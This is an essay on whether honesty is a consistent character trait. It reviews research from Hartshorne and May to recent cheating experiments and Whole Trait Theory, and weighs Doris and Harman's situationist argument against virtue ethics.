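Epstein's other studies included reports by peers and objective measures, such as heart rate and borrowing a pencil from the tutor, and again longer periods of observation gave higher correlations. However, his studies averaged behavior over time. They are strong evidence of temporal stability, meaning that a person's average over one fortnight resembles her average over the next, as long as her life contains much the same mixture of situations, but Mischel mainly doubted cross-situational consistency.

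Mischel and Philip Peake made this point in a 1982 study of college students. They asked students which behaviors and settings were relevant to conscientiousness and friendliness, so that the categories would make sense to the people they observed. They then recorded conscientious behavior in classrooms, dormitories and the library repeatedly during a semester. Averaging over occasions made each behavior look much more stable, as Epstein had found, but it did not increase the correlations between different behaviors by a comparable amount. According to Mischel, the students' impressions of their own consistency were strongly related to how stable their behavior was within similar situations, but unrelated to how much it varied between different ones.

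One could also average over the situations themselves, which would raise the correlations. Mischel and Peake objected that this bypasses the question, because it removes the differences between situations that the dispute is about. Clara, for example, is honest with money but not with marks. If her scores for the two were combined every week, the total would be steady and close to the middle of the scale. It would be reliable, but it would not predict her conduct with money or with marks.

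Mischel and Shoda compare the method to describing the weather by averages alone. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles. But a meteorologist who studied only such averages would give up the chance to explain why the weather changes or to forecast it on a given day.

Conley reanalyzed Mischel and Peake's data by other methods, as did Paunonen and Jackson, and both reanalyses found substantially more consistency across situations. New data also suggested greater consistency. For *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (1984), Diener and Larsen gave 42 students watches that sounded at two random times each day for six weeks. The students recorded how they felt and what they were doing at each alarm, producing 3,512 reports. Diener and Larsen compared each student's responses at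 work and at leisure, alone and in company, and in novel and familiar situations.

They found that single responses were seldom very consistent, but that averages tended to be both stable over time and consistent across situations. The most stable responses were also the most consistent. Krahé takes this result and the reanalyses as evidence that stability and consistency are more closely related than Mischel and Peake had supposed, and that aggregation can reveal both.

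That conclusion is reasonable for personality in general, but it applies poorly to honesty. Diener and Larsen's data were mostly reports of feelings, which they expected to be more consistent than conduct because rewards and penalties for conduct differ from one situation to another. A person has about as much to lose by being cheerful at work as at leisure. But taking a dime and changing a mark differ in what a child gains, whom she wrongs and how likely she thinks she is to be caught.

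### Separating local traits from noise

Nelsen, Grinder and Mutterer broke inconsistency in honesty into parts in *Sources of Variance in Behavioral Measures of Honesty in Temptation Situations* (1969). They gave 106 sixth graders six tasks on which it was possible to cheat, and divided the variance in the scores according to its source:

| Source | Meaning | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Some children cheat more than others over all the tasks | 15–26% |
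| Tasks | Some tasks produce more cheating than others | 13–14% |
| Interaction and error | A child cheats more or less on a task than her general level and the task's difficulty would lead one to expect | 60–71% |

These results agree well with Hartshorne and May's. Once the differences between tasks are set aside, differences between people account for 17 to 30 percent of the remaining variance. If scores are equally spread out on each task, that proportion equals the average correlation between the tasks, and Hartshorne and May's 0.20 falls within the range.

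The table also shows that the tasks accounted for no more of the variance than the children did. Most of it came from particular children doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks, so the common summary of this research, that the situation determines behavior, is too simple.

This large remainder could have two causes. One is an interaction between persons and tasks, which is a lasting pattern like Clara's. A child with such a pattern has local traits. The other is error, or noise, which is everything that would not recur, including a scorer's slip, a passing mood or an examiner who happened to look up. Researchers with only one score for each child on each task cannot separate the two. They would see that Clara did badly on the spelling test, but not whether she would do so again.

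Repeating the same task solves this problem. In two invented schools, Northside and Southside, cheating on task A and cheating on task B correlate at 0.20, and general honesty accounts for 20 percent of the variance on each task. At Northside, the other 80 percent is noise. At Southside, stable local traits account for 60 percent and noise for 20 percent, and a child's local traits for different tasks are unrelated.

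| What the researchers correlate | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| One trial of A with one trial of B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total on 20 different tasks with total on 20 others | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One trial of A with another trial of A | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average of ten trials of A with average of ten trials of B | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The first two rows are the same for both schools. A researcher who gave each task only once could therefore apply the Spearman–Brown formula correctly to any number of different tasks and still not know which school she was in. The formula depends only on the average correlation between tasks, so it works equally well whether the rest of the variance is noise or local traits.

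Repeating one task is enough to tell the schools apart. A Southside child brings the same general honesty and the same local trait to task A each time, so only 20 percent of the variance changes between trials. The last row shows how differently averaging affects the two schools. At Northside, averaging ten trials removes most of the noise that hid the general trait in single trials. Southside has little noise to remove, and no number of repetitions could raise the correlation between A and B above 0.25, because the local traits are real and do not average out.

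Mischel and Peake's own analysis of their college data resembles Southside, since averaging over occasions raised stability much more than consistency. The later reanalyses put the students closer to Northside. For honesty itself, Hartshorne and May found that children's scores on nearly identical tests agreed better than their scores on very different ones. That would not have happened if all of the children's inconsistency had been noise, so part of it must have followed a pattern. The size of that part is hard to estimate because the similar tests were not exact repetitions.

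The most direct use of repeated observation comes from another summer camp. Mischel and Shoda describe a study of children aged 7 to 13 in which observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the child behaved in five recurring situations:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened her
- another child approached her in a friendly way
- an adult praised her
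- an adult warned her
- an adult punished her with time out

The researchers converted each child's behavior in each situation into a distance above or below the average for that situation. This removed the effect of the situation itself, since nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then divided each child's encounters into two sets and compared the patterns. If variation around a child's general level were only noise, the average correlation between the two patterns would be zero.

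Many of the patterns recurred. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. The correlation between the two halves of this child's record was 0.89. For Child 28, who had a different pattern, it was 0.49. Mischel accepts that much of the variation between situations was random, but he concludes that individuals have stable patterns of this kind. The camp treated children with behavior problems, particularly aggression, so the results show that such patterns exist but not how strong they are for honesty in ordinary pupils.

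A similar study of honesty would have to put the same children through the same few temptations many times, which is harder than watching them quarrel. A child who changes her answers once and gets away with it may do so more boldly next time, while another may begin to suspect a trap. In either case, the earlier trials would affect the later ones, so a strong correlation between trials might reflect a habit that the experiment had created.

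Some noise also comes from real instability in the people being tested. Diener and Larsen observe that researchers cannot completely separate this instability from the unreliability of their instruments. A scorer who misreads a paper introduces a measurement error, but a child who keeps a dime on Monday and returns one on Tuesday for no lasting reason really is unsteady in her honesty. Averaging removes both kinds of noise from the data, although only the scorer's mistake is irrelevant to whether the child is honest.

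Even a perfectly stable pattern of behavior can have more than one explanation. Gordon Allport, an early critic of Hartshorne and May, objected in 1937 that they had decided for themselves which acts belonged together. Krahé gives the example of a child who might lie because she fears punishment but never steal because she has plenty of pocket money. Repeated tests would show that she reliably lies and doesn't steal, but not whether she has two unrelated dispositions or a single policy of deceiving people only when she has something to fear.

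## How consistent adults are in their honesty

Adults might be more consistent than the children in these studies, who were still learning what counts as cheating, although Hartshorne and May found no increase in consistency between fifth and eighth grade. The evidence on adults comes from tasks in which they can cheat for money, from records of their daily lives, and from attempts to make them more honest.

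### Cheating for money

In a coin-flip task, a participant flips a coin in private and reports the result. Heads might earn her a few dollars and tails nothing. In a die-roll task, higher numbers usually pay more, so she can also exaggerate a little by reporting a 3 as a 4. In a matrix task, she searches grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10 and then scores her own work, much as Hartshorne and May's pupils did. In a sender–receiver game, she knows which of two options pays another player more, and she earns more if she misleads him into choosing the one that pays him less.

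A person who lies about a private coin or die runs no risk, because she could have won honestly. For the same reason, researchers cannot tell which individuals lied. They can only estimate how many people did, from the number of wins beyond what chance would produce. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies*, express the relationship as:

*P* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

Here *p* is the chance of winning honestly, *P* is the share of people who claim a win, and *d* is the share who would claim one whatever happened. Rearranging gives *d* = (*P* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). If 75 percent of people report heads, *d* is 0.25 / 0.5, or 50 percent. Half of that 50 percent actually flipped heads, so only 25 percent of all participants lied.

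*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), the largest statistical summary of such tasks, combined 565 experiments covering 44,050 choices. It estimated that 30 percent of people were liars in coin-flip tasks, 48 percent in matrix tasks and 52 percent in die-roll tasks. Men lied slightly more often than women (42 against 38 percent), and older people slightly less often than younger ones. The rate of liars was 49 percent in laboratory experiments and 26 percent in field experiments. Adjusting for other differences between the studies narrowed this gap to 15 percentage points.

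These averages are rough. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on their statistics blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) objected that the averages depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. In one paper, people were offered a Lindt chocolate for reporting the right side of a coin. Because the paper covered 16 countries and three conditions, it was counted 48 times, and counting it once would have raised the coin-flip figure from 30 to 35 percent. In another experiment, 60 people each flipped a coin four times and earned a euro for each tails. The summary recorded all of them as liars because nobody reported zero tails, although only about four people should have flipped none. Gerlach and colleagues corrected some errors and recalculated the rates as 30 percent for coin flips and 50 percent for die rolls, but agreed that controlled experiments are a better way to find out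 why the tasks differ.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Hertwig concluded that dishonesty depends on the conditions people face as well as on the individual. The summary supports this by showing that rates of cheating change with the task. Because it mostly compares different people in different experiments, it does not show whether the same people are the most honest in each task.

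### Whether the same adults cheat again

One personality measure does predict who will cheat. Honesty–Humility, one of six dimensions in the widely used HEXACO model of personality, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Heck and colleagues reanalyzed 16 studies, with 5,002 responses, in which people filled in a HEXACO questionnaire and had one opportunity to cheat. About 26 percent overall were prepared to cheat. The estimate was 38.1 percent for people one standard deviation below average on Honesty–Humility and 14.8 percent for people one standard deviation above. The other personality dimensions added almost nothing to the prediction.

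Even the questionnaire's items on modesty and greed predicted cheating, though they are less obviously related to it than the item that asks whether the person would steal a million dollars if she could never get caught. The link was no weaker in the studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, so people were probably not just trying to match their earlier answers. The measure is much better at comparing groups than at identifying individual cheats, because even among people who score one standard deviation below average, most would not cheat.

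Testing whether a person who cheats once will cheat again is harder, because luck obscures the answer. Suppose that 800 people flip a coin in private on two occasions. Two hundred of them always report heads, and the other 600 always tell the truth. Nobody could be more consistent than these people, yet their reports would look like this:

| | Heads on second occasion | Tails on second occasion | Total |
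|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on first occasion | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Tails on first occasion | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 800 |

Of those who report heads the first time, 70 percent report heads again, compared with 50 percent of those who first report tails. The correlation is only 0.20. Hartshorne and May's average correlation happens to be the same, but they had a record of each child's real answers, so this kind of luck does not explain their result.

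Isabel Thielmann and three colleagues gave 1,916 people three opportunities to cheat, up to three years apart (University of Marburg, *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations*, 2024). They varied the task, the size of the reward, and whether the reward was money or a chance to avoid tedious work. They analyzed the results with a statistical model they had developed to allow for luck, and found that dishonesty was strongly consistent in most cases.

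In all three tasks, however, one answer paid more and nobody could check it. Thielmann argues in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar* (2025) that comparing such similar situations is the fairest test, and that earlier researchers found little consistency because they compared very different ones. But people who doubt that honesty is a global trait are concerned with those very different situations. They can accept that some adults have a stable disposition to lie for a reward when nobody can find out, since that could be a local trait. Hartshorne and May's pupils also behaved more consistently across similar tests. The new result shows that this sort of consistency can last for years and hold when the reward changes. Thielmann herself warns against generalizing too freely from one situation to another.

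### Cheating inside and outside the laboratory

A harder test is whether people who cheat in an experiment also cheat in ordinary life. *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (Dai, Galeotti and Villeval, 2016) examined this in Lyon. Recruiters invited passengers getting off buses and trams to a study nearby and told them to keep their used tickets, which the researchers would replace at the end. Of the 244 who took part, 142 could later show a valid ticket and 102 could not. Another 35 participants came from the office where they had just paid a fine for traveling without one.

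Each passenger rolled a three-colored die inside a cup that only she could see into. Red paid €5, yellow €3 and blue nothing. An honest group should report each color about a third of the time.

| Group | Red (€5) | Yellow (€3) | Blue (€0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed a valid ticket | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| Had no valid ticket | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| Had just paid a fine | 43% | 40% | 17% |

Passengers without a ticket lied more, although many ticket holders must have lied too. The figures for the first two groups imply a correlation of about 0.18 between traveling without a ticket and reporting red. The correlation with lying itself is probably stronger, because some people who reported red had really rolled it.

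The passengers who had just paid a fine reported colors much as ticket holders did. The fine may have made them more careful, or people who pay their fines may be more honest than other fare dodgers. But their honesty did not fully carry over to a second game, in which participants decided whether to buy tickets for an imaginary bus that had no inspectors. Those who had just paid a fine went without a ticket on 42 percent of trips, nearly as often as the passengers who had no valid ticket that day (45 percent).

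Thirty-three passengers had no ticket but said that they never traveled without one. They reported red as often as the passengers who admitted dodging fares, but on the imaginary bus they skipped the fare on only 23 percent of trips, compared with 55 percent for the admitted dodgers. The experimenters could see each person's choices in the bus game but not the die. Dai and colleagues suggest that these passengers cared about looking honest, though the group is too small to settle the matter. If they did, they resemble Ellen, whose honesty depends on her wish to make a good impression, and their conduct was less erratic than it appears.

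Other comparisons have given mixed results. Dai and colleagues cite a study in India by Hanna and Wang, in which nurses who reported better die rolls were more often absent from work, and one by Cohn and Maréchal, in which cheating on a coin toss predicted pupils' misbehavior at school. In List's study of market sellers, cheating in an abstract laboratory game had little relation to cheating elsewhere, but only 17 of the sellers were dishonest. Albertazzi also reported no significant correlation between cheating in a laboratory and cheating outside it. A modest link seems likely, at least for petty fraud.

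Outside the laboratory, people can also choose their situations. Houdek, Bahník and colleagues (2021), in *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, let participants choose between two similar tasks, only one of which allowed cheating. Those who chose that task claimed more success at it than people randomly assigned to it. If dishonest people seek out chances to cheat and honest people avoid them, the two groups will differ more in daily life than in an experiment that gives everyone the same temptation.

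### Truthfulness in daily life

Most adults rarely roll a die in private for money. To study more ordinary honesty, psychologists at Wake Forest University ran six studies with 2,797 people and developed two questionnaires. One measures how truthful a person is in general. The other measures how truthful she was in a particular conversation, including whether she wanted the other person to know the truth and whether she thought telling it was right.

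In one study, 543 people divided the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or having dinner with friends. They called themselves completely honest in 81 percent of the 3,365 episodes they rated. In another, 199 people recalled up to ten occasions when they had a particular goal. They were less truthful than average when they wanted to escape blame, leave a conversation or get out of doing something, and more truthful when they had to deliver bad news or give instructions. People's scores for general truthfulness correlated at 0.25 with their truthfulness on a single occasion and at 0.53 with their average over all the occasions. One would expect averaging to raise the correlation.

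About 90 percent of the variance in that study was between situations and only 10 percent between people. In the last study, 181 people described their recent conversations up to twice a day for three weeks, producing 5,376 reports, and only 48 percent of the variance was within people. The results probably differed because the earlier study asked everyone about situations chosen to encourage either truth or lies, while the later one covered whatever happened to people. Participants will look less consistent the more the situations in a study differ, so there may be no single answer to how much honesty depends on the person.

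The researchers in the three-week study listed about twenty features that a conversation might have, such as being awkward or involving negative feedback, but together these explained only 3 percent of the variance in honesty. The rest of the variation within each person might be noise or might reflect patterns peculiar to that person, like Clara's.

The studies also relied on people to report their own honesty. A dishonest person may exaggerate it, and someone who always rates herself highly will appear more consistent than she is.

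Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan also relied on self-reports, but asked people how many lies they told. In their 2022 study, 632 people kept a daily count for 91 days. They reported 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day, but few people stayed close to that average. Around three quarters consistently told few lies, while a small number of prolific liars told most of the lies.

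The researchers wanted to know whether a high count came from a habitual liar or from an ordinary person having a bad day, and they found both. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58 percent of the variance, and day-to-day changes for about 42 percent. Like Epstein's daily records, these counts are better evidence of temporal stability than of cross-situational consistency, since someone who lies to her boss every day and never to her friends would have a steady count.

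Nearly nine in ten of the recorded lies were white lies, which may have little to do with cheating for money. When the Wake Forest psychologists gave people a chance to lie to spare someone's feelings, those with higher Honesty–Humility scores were slightly more likely to do so (correlation 0.11). The people least likely to lie for a reward may therefore be a little more likely to lie out of kindness. Combining the two kinds of lie would hide this difference, which concern for others could explain.

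### Attempts to make people more honest

If trivial changes to a situation greatly altered people's honesty, their traits could have little effect on it. For some years psychologists thought they had found such changes. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, proposed that people want to profit from cheating but also to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as their self-image allows. A reminder of morality should therefore reduce cheating. In one experiment, some participants tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others recalled ten books they had read in high school. When both groups could cheat on a matrix task, the Commandments group claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer matrices on average.

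Twenty-five research teams published repetitions of this experiment in 2018, with 5,786 participants in all. In the main analysis, which used 19 of the repetitions, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more matrices on average than the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A similar idea was to have people sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. In a 2012 paper, Mazar, Ariely and three colleagues reported that this made people more honest. Their evidence included data from car insurance customers who stated how far they had driven. Some government agencies adopted the practice. In 2020, the same researchers and others reported six new experiments with a total of 5,794 people, in which signing first had no effect. The next year, Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had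 fabricated the insurance data. The distances were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, which real driving would not produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper.

Explicit promises to be honest have worked better. In a trial published in 2024, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could evade tax on their earnings. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, which experts had proposed and selected. Ten improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The others had no clear effect, and the experts did not correctly predict which would work best.

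Smaller laboratory experiments suggest that an oath can also make people more consistent. Participants who had taken one tended either to tell the truth each time or to keep lying, and those who lied barely reduced the size of their lies. The oath may lead people to decide once whether to be honest, instead of at every opportunity.

Little evidence now supports the claim that an incidental cue, such as a religious memory or the position of a signature, makes adults noticeably more honest. Gerlach and colleagues found less lying in experiments that included ethical reminders, but nearly all of that effect came from sender–receiver games, in which a lie costs another person money. They also found that published results were biased for almost every measure of dishonesty. The evidence is stronger for changes to what people have promised or to whether anyone can find out what they did. An honest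 person might also respond to some of these changes, since a promise gives her another reason to tell the truth. The failed replications weaken one argument against traits, but they do not show that people are consistent.

### Whole Trait Theory

Adults' honesty varies a great deal from one moment to the next, but each person's average is fairly stable. The psychologist William Fleeson proposed in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that this is true of personality in general, so both sides of the debate were right. Traits predict a person's behavior poorly at a given moment but well over long periods. Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed this idea into Whole Trait Theory.

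In this theory, a state of truthfulness is how truthful a person is over a few minutes or hours. The trait is the distribution of all her states, meaning how often she shows each level. The invented figures below are ratings of two people's truthfulness in 100 conversations each, where 5 means completely truthful.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 60 | 4.38 |
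| Karl | 10 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 3.35 |

People's truthfulness can vary widely between conversations even when the difference between them is stable. Ines is clearly more truthful than Karl overall, and if both distributions are stable, she will be next month too. But both have conversations at every point on the scale. If someone picked one conversation at random from each, Karl would be the more truthful about one time in seven.

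The other half of the theory uses people's goals, beliefs and interpretations to explain the states. The three-week study at Wake Forest supported this. People were less truthful when they wanted to avoid disapproval or protect someone's feelings, and more truthful when they wanted to show respect or pass on information the other person needed.

According to the theory, people have traits to varying degrees. This fits the data but does not settle what philosophers want to know. Ines has a high average, but her five least truthful conversations may be the only ones in which telling the truth would have had a downside for her. The philosopher Christian Miller thinks most people have mixed traits, which are neither virtues nor vices.

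A distribution also omits which state occurred in which situation. Clara is always honest with money and honest on one in ten of the tests she marks herself, so if she does both equally often, she is honest 55 percent of the time. A classmate who is honest 55 percent of the time in both situations, in no particular pattern, would have the same distribution. Only the explanatory half of the theory could distinguish them, and only by identifying the goals behind their conduct.

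## The situationist argument that honesty is not a global trait

Psychologists can accept that people are honest to varying degrees and that their honesty changes with the situation. Many virtue theorists set a stricter standard, which requires an honest person to stay honest even when the situation makes it difficult. Doris and Harman argue that there is little evidence that many such people exist, and that this is a problem for an ethics built around them.

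### Globalism

In *Character and Consistency*, Doris gives the name globalism to the view of character he attacks. It combines three theses:

- **Consistency:** a person who has a trait shows it reliably across many kinds of relevant situation, including ones that make it hard to show.
- **Stability:** she shows it reliably when the same kind of situation recurs.
- **Evaluative integration:** a person with one good trait is more likely to have other good traits, and likewise for bad ones. An honest person, for example, would tend to be loyal and brave too.

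Doris rejects consistency and evaluative integration but accepts a version of stability. He can do this because someone like Clara can be stable without being consistent. Consistency also does not imply integration, since someone could be both honest and cruel in every situation.

Evaluative integration is a weaker claim than Aristotle's view that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all. The philosopher Neera Badhwar has defended a compromise in which virtues go together only within one area of life, such as work or marriage. That would explain how an upright public official can be an unfaithful husband. Doris thinks even this is too strong, because he expects good and bad traits to coexist within a single area. On his view, Clara, who handles both the money and the marks at school, could be honest with one and dishonest with the other.

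If honesty is one trait, Clara's conduct is inconsistent and counts against the consistency thesis. If respect for property and truthful reporting are separate traits, she may have one and lack the other, which counts against the integration thesis instead. Doris rejects both theses, so her case supports his view either way.

### Why unfavorable situations count most

Doris gives most weight to diagnostic situations, in which some people behave well and others do not. Swanson, in *John Doris' Excellence Adventure*, illustrates the reason with a congregation in which everyone puts money in the collection box every Sunday, so giving there does not show that any particular member is charitable. If only a few members also give in situations where most do not, their own dispositions better explain their giving. Doris allows that everyone could in principle have a given trait, but variation between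 people matters to him because it suggests that the situation itself does little to produce the good behavior.

Some invented figures make the reasoning exact. Suppose that one child in five has honesty as a global trait, and that children behave as follows:

| | Teacher watching | Nobody watching, good mark at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the trait who act honestly | 99% | 90% |
| Other children who act honestly | 95% | 30% |
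| Chance that a child who acts honestly has the trait | 21% | 43% |
| Chance that a child who acts dishonestly has the trait | 5% | 3% |

When nobody is watching, 18 of every 20 children with the trait act honestly, and so do 24 of every 80 without it. A child who acts honestly therefore has an 18 in 42 chance, or 43 percent, of having the trait. When the teacher is watching, honest conduct hardly changes the original estimate of 20 percent.

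Dishonest conduct, by contrast, is strong evidence in both situations that a person lacks the trait. Doris can therefore use experiments in which doing the right thing was easy, because failing an easy test gives others good reason to doubt that a person is honest, even though passing it proves little.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

Philosophers have set out the situationist argument in several ways. A simple version runs:

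1. A virtue, such as honesty, is a global trait.
2. If most people had global traits, they would act consistently across the situations relevant to those traits.
3. Systematic observation does not find that consistency.
4. So most people lack the virtues.
5. So an ethics built on the virtues rests on a mistaken psychology.

Premise 1 is a claim about what virtue theorists and ordinary people mean, so the evidence for it is what they have written and said. Doris quotes the philosopher N. J. H. Dent, who expects a virtue to produce the right behavior in "ever-various and novel situations". In *Situacionismo filosófico*, De Borba separates this textual basis of the argument from its experimental basis. The separation is useful because Doris's argument fails if he has misread the virtue theorists, however good the experiments are.

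Premise 1 is plausible for honesty. Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, distinguishes high-fidelity virtues, which require nearly perfect consistency, from low-fidelity virtues, which require less, though still much more than one would expect of someone without the virtue. A person who gives to charity at one opportunity in five may still be charitable. But honesty is a high-fidelity virtue, so someone who refrains from stealing 70 percent of the time is not honest.

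Premise 2 needs evidence that the situations being compared call for the same trait. Researchers who choose the situations themselves may get this wrong, and some virtue theorists object that participants understood the situations differently than the researchers did.

The best evidence for premise 3 would come from watching the same people in many different situations. Hartshorne and May did this for honesty, and their weak correlations support the premise. Most of the experiments that philosophers cite observed each person only once, so they cannot show that anyone was inconsistent. They can, however, set a limit on how many people have a global trait. If a share *s* of people have the trait, and each of them would act well in the situation with a probability of at least *q*, then the share *h* who act well must be at least *s* × *q*. It follows that:

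*s* ≤ *h* / *q*

If 10 percent of people help a stranger in some situation, and a compassionate person would help at least 80 percent of the time, then at most 12.5 percent of people are compassionate, leaving aside sampling error. This result is only as reliable as the 80 percent assumption, which should be lower the more the situation would excuse a compassionate person from helping.

If the first three premises are true, step 4 follows, but it applies only to most people. The same reasoning applies to vices. If dishonesty is a global trait too, Clara is neither an honest person nor a dishonest one, since she is reliable with money but equally unreliable with marks.

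Step 5 needs a further premise, that virtue ethics depends on many people having the virtues or being able to acquire them. Alfano thinks it does. He says the situationist's real targets are the claims that virtues make people consistent, that they help to explain and predict behavior, and that almost anyone can reliably act as a virtuous person would. Doris and Stich (2012), in *As a Matter of Fact*, add that if virtue is very rare, it is unclear how teaching it could morally educate everyone. Virtue theorists who have always expected virtue to be rare resist the argument at this step.

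### How much of the case is about honesty

Honesty supplied situationism with its first large study, but Doris (2002), in *Lack of Character*, introduces the subject with experiments on helping and takes compassion as his main test case. None of the five experiments that Doris and Stich list is about honesty. Those five, and a study of bystanders that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also describes in its review of Doris's book, have held up unequally:

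- **Noise:** Mathews and Canon found that 80 percent of people helped an apparently injured man who had dropped some books when the street was at its normal noise level, but only 15 percent did when a lawnmower was running nearby, a result that has had little direct replication.
- **Hurry:** Darley and Batson found that 63 percent of seminary students with time to spare, but only 10 percent of those in a great hurry, helped a man who seemed to be in distress, though only 40 students took part and this study too has had little direct replication.
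- **A found dime:** Isen and Levin found that 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime helped a woman pick up her papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had not, but two attempts to repeat the experiment in the 1970s failed.
- **Bystanders:** The presence of passive bystanders cut the share of people who responded to an apparent emergency from 70 to 7 percent, and a large statistical summary in 2011 confirmed that bystanders reduce helping, though less so when the emergency is dangerous.
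- **Obedience:** Stanley Milgram found that 26 of the 40 people in his initial study, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, obeyed an experimenter's requests to give what seemed to be ever stronger electric shocks until they reached the limit, and Jerry Burger found similar obedience in 2009, although for ethical reasons he stopped the procedure much earlier.
- **A mock prison:** Haney, Banks and Zimbardo reported that students playing guards soon became cruel, but Thibault Le Texier found in the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards, and a later British study had a different outcome.

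Doris and Stich think the most telling fact about these experiments is how slight the influences were. It is unsurprising that people behave badly under great pressure, but a compassionate person should not need to find a dime before helping someone. Yet the dime experiment, which had the most trivial influence, is among the least well supported. The best-supported findings concern more serious pressures, namely an insistent authority and the inaction of other people.

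The evidence on honesty has a similar weakness. De Borba's version of the argument assumes that morally irrelevant features of a situation predictably change how people behave. For honesty, the best-known evidence was that recalling the Ten Commandments or signing at the top of a form reduced cheating, but neither effect held up in replications. Alfano distinguishes the situationist claim from the familiar point that people give in to temptation, because a noise or a mood is not a temptation. But Hartshorne and May's tests all involved temptations. They support the claim that a child who resists one temptation may yield to another, which is enough for premise 3, but they do not show that trivial features of a situation control whether children are honest.

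Situationists also hold that behavior varies more with the situation than with the person. The honesty data do not support this, since in the study by Nelsen, Grinder and Mutterer, differences between tasks accounted for no more of the variance in cheating than differences between children did.

A single act of cheating is better evidence against honesty than a single failure to help is against compassion. Nobody can help every stranger, so a person who hurries past one may still be compassionate and have done her share elsewhere. But being honest all week does not entitle a pupil to cheat on Friday. It is therefore risky to apply conclusions about one trait to the other, and the case against honesty as a global trait rests mainly on the children's tests and the later studies of cheating.

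### Harman's claim and Doris's claim

Harman originally drew the stronger conclusion that there is "no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense", according to the abstract of his 1999 article on PhilArchive. He argued that people believe in traits because they explain actions by the agent's character and overlook the situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. A teacher who has watched Clara only with the trip money might make this error by concluding that she is honest, when a different task would have given a different impression.

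As Montmarquet (2003) reads them in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, Harman and Doris argue that character traits are broad dispositions that help to explain behavior, that research indicates situations explain behavior and traits do not, and that character traits therefore do not exist. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, because showing that hurry makes people less helpful does not show that character makes no difference among people who are equally hurried. There is direct evidence that character makes a difference to cheating. Heck and colleagues found that people who scored low on a questionnaire about honesty and humility were more than twice as likely to be willing to cheat as people who scored high.

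Harman (2009) takes a more cautious position in *Skepticism about Character Traits* than in his earlier work. He claims only that social psychology undermines people's confidence that character traits obviously exist, and denies that it shows there are none. He compares someone who believes in traits because of personal experience to a psychotherapist who believes in their own method for the same reason. Both may be right, but they need better evidence than their impressions.

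Doris and Stich accept that traits exist, since people plainly differ in lasting ways, and they call it misleading to read situationism as denying this. They claim that the evidence gives very little support to the idea of traits as robust dispositions, Doris's term for global traits. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Doris holds that such traits are much rarer than people think, not that nobody has one. Metapsychology's *Lack of Character* gives examples of the narrower traits he would put in their place, such as being honest about excess change or on tax returns.

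Part of this disagreement is about words. Harman counts only broad dispositions as character traits, so he could agree with everything Doris says about Clara's local traits and still deny that she has any character traits. The rest is about how much the evidence shows. If psychologists found a modest number of people who were honest everywhere, that would refute Harman's early claim but not Doris's.

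Doris advises people to notice and avoid the situations that lead them astray, instead of trusting their characters. Clara, for example, could ask a classmate to grade her test. Harman puts more weight on arranging institutions to keep people out of such situations, so he would presumably want the school to stop letting pupils grade themselves. Neither remedy requires Clara to become more honest, and either could work even if some people do have global traits.

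### Local traits and fragmentation

On Doris's account, Clara has one local trait for other people's money and another for marks she gives herself, and she may have many more. She might tell her mother the truth about where she has been, lie to her grandmother about liking a present, and follow the rules in chess but not in cards.

Doris calls a personality fragmented when it is a collection of local traits, some good and some bad, with no general honesty behind the good ones. If Clara's teacher asked what she is "really" like, Doris would describe all of her local traits. He would not treat what she did with the envelope as her true character and what she did with the answer key as a lapse.

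This account can explain why people seem more consistent than they are. Most of us see any one person in the same few settings, again and again. The treasurer of the class trip sees Clara only when she is handling money, so her conduct looks perfectly consistent to him. Doris thinks that much of the regularity people attribute to global traits comes from stable local traits and recurring situations.

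Fragmentation is a stronger claim than inconsistency. The weak correlations between honesty tests do not establish fragmentation, because children who behave erratically would produce them just as easily as children like Clara.

### How narrow a trait may become

Doris's account sets no limit on how finely a trait can be divided. In *The Fragmentation of Character*, a later chapter of the same book, Doris (2002) divides courage into physical and moral courage. He then divides physical courage into courage on the battlefield, in storms, at heights and with wild animals, and suggests that a soldier might be brave under rifle fire but not under artillery fire. The same procedure would give Clara one trait for spelling tests and another for arithmetic tests, and the spelling trait could be divided again by weekday and weather.

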